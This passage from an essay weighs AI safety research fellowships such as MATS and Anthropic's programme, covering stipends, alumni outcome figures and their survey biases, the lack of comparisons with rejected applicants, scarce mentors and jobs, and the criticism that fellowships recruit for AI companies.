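Fellowships reduce these risks by giving newcomers money, a mentor and a first project. MATS, one of the largest, had trained 446 fellows in four years, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing power, plus housing and meals. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. It has since added an autumn intake (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*) and now runs three programmes a year.

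Anthropic's own fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has trained more than 200 since early 2025. The current version lasts four months. Applicants do not need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning. At the advertised rate of $3,850 a week, a fellow's stipend comes to roughly $67,000, and the computing budget adds about $60,000. That is a lot for a beginner but very little compared with what AI companies pay experienced researchers.

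Most figures on what fellows do next come from the programmes themselves. MATS says in one advertisement that about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and in another that this covers only people who finished before 2025. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar figure of 78 per cent from an earlier survey, with 49 per cent in alignment jobs or internships and 29 per cent doing alignment research independently. But only 46 per cent of alumni replied. If none of the others worked on alignment, the true figure would be 36 per cent.

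Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35 per cent of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. In an earlier advertisement, Anthropic said that over 80 per cent of fellows had produced papers. The newer figure may be lower because recent fellows have not finished their papers or because some finished papers have not been published, so the difference does not necessarily mean that the programme got worse.

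In the main outside count, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found about 80 per cent still working in AI safety. Clay judged this by eye, without a formal definition, and calls the result directional. The sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field have less reason to do.

### Would they have gone into safety anyway?

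The share of a fellowship's alumni who work in safety is not enough to tell whether the fellowship changed anyone's career. Suppose 80 out of 100 alumni work in safety. If 75 out of 100 similar people who narrowly missed a place do too, the fellowship changed the direction of about five careers. If only 30 do, it changed about 50.

None of the 17 AI safety training programmes that an evaluation specialist recently checked had published such a comparison. Some programmes ask alumni what would have happened without them. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78 per cent said that their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme, but 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another route into AI safety. In a 2025 survey by MATS, alumni credited the programme with better research skills (32 people), a stronger CV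 (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS warns that satisfied and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

Applicants just above and just below a programme's cut-off are probably much alike, so, as with grants, a programme could get better evidence of its effect by checking what the people it nearly accepted went on to work on. MATS found that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, and that a programming test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Applications are more informative than these results suggest, because mentors rate only the people who got in.

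Thijs Bol and colleagues made a similar comparison between winners and rejected applicants for early-career research grants in the Netherlands. According to *Study* in The Scientist, the winners later received more funding, partly because the rejected applicants were less likely to apply again. A safety fellowship could produce the same pattern. If rejection leads applicants to give up on safety, the gap between the two groups will overstate the fellowship's benefit.

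Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, has argued against choosing fellows by lottery, although a lottery would give a cleaner comparison. Mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and useful results might take 6 to 18 months, which Kidd considers a long time when advanced AI may be only a few years away. Kidd also says the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, even if they would have arrived eventually. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but looking up past applicants would not affect current fellows and could also show whether alumni found safety jobs sooner.

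Comparing people near the cut-off would reveal little about the very best fellows, and some organisers think a few such fellows account for most of a programme's value. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, says the organisation would not exist without MATS. But exceptional applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so their later achievements do not show how much the fellowship added.

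Even if a fellowship changes someone's path, it may not add to the total amount of safety research. When an alumnus takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the field gains only if that candidate finds safety work elsewhere. To find out, researchers would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

### Permanent posts and supervisors

Early training has little lasting effect on a field if there are no jobs afterwards. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, several times the roughly 600 full-time technical posts in the 2025 count. That count was incomplete, and some people complete more than one fellowship, but the gap is still wide. Clay found that 11 per cent of alumni did a second fellowship. Some may have wanted more training, and others may not have found a job.

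Leaders in the field nevertheless complain of a shortage of talent, because organisations mainly lack experienced people who can supervise others. Kidd says strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Adding a hundred places for beginners would therefore do less good if nobody were available to guide them.

University posts could relieve this shortage, though slowly. A professor who always has five doctoral students, each staying for five years, trains about 30 people in a 30-year career, and some of them become supervisors too. The NIH programme seems to have spread its style of research this way. Many of its alumni took jobs in American medical schools, which were expanding after the war. In a later version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues report that the alumni trained more successful researchers than similar physicians did.

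A safety researcher who wants a professorship may have to compete with capability researchers for a general machine learning job. Hiring committees look for steady publication at the main conferences, which favours the more popular safety subjects. A funder could pay for a professorship reserved for safety, but a professor appointed in 2027 would probably not see a first student finish before 2032. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people prominent in work on existential risk, the median respondent gave an even chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Anyone who shares that view has reason to prefer fellowships, because they produce researchers in months.

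For students, the choice of supervisor may matter more than a fellowship. Someone who spends a summer on AI control and then starts a doctorate with a computer vision researcher may have to work on computer vision, because the supervisor's grant pays for that. A stipend that belongs to the student would remove this constraint, but the student would still need someone who can judge the work. A fellowship mentor could help by co-supervising from outside, or by writing a reference, which seems to reduce the penalty for changing discipline.

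### Recruitment for AI companies

Critics complain that safety fellowships have become internships for the companies building the most powerful AI. Besides objecting more generally to working at these companies, they argue that researchers who join come under pressure to understate the dangers. Defenders usually reply that whoever builds the most advanced AI should have an excellent safety team, and that these companies offer young researchers access to the best models and a good place to learn engineering.

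The available figures suggest few fellows go straight into capability work. Clay estimated that about 4.5 per cent of alumni, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who said they worked on capabilities, two of whom were training new models at Anthropic. These counts miss people who did not answer or have no public profile. Nobody has published a figure for how many people later move from a company's safety team to its capability teams.

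Company fellowships also influence which safety problems newcomers take up. Anthropic's mentors propose projects that match the company's priorities, and fellows choose among these and help shape them. The NIH programme, by contrast, tried to let physicians pursue their own research problems rather than their supervisors'. A company fellowship also may not provide the access that its defenders value. Anthropic says its fellows mainly use outside tools, such as models anyone can download, so most would have to join the company to study its unreleased systems.

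Anthropic has since widened its fellowship beyond safety. It now has separate streams for reinforcement learning and for making machine learning systems perform better, both likely to involve capability problems. Applicants can state a preference, but the company considers them for every stream by default, so someone who applies to work on safety could get an offer to work on something else.
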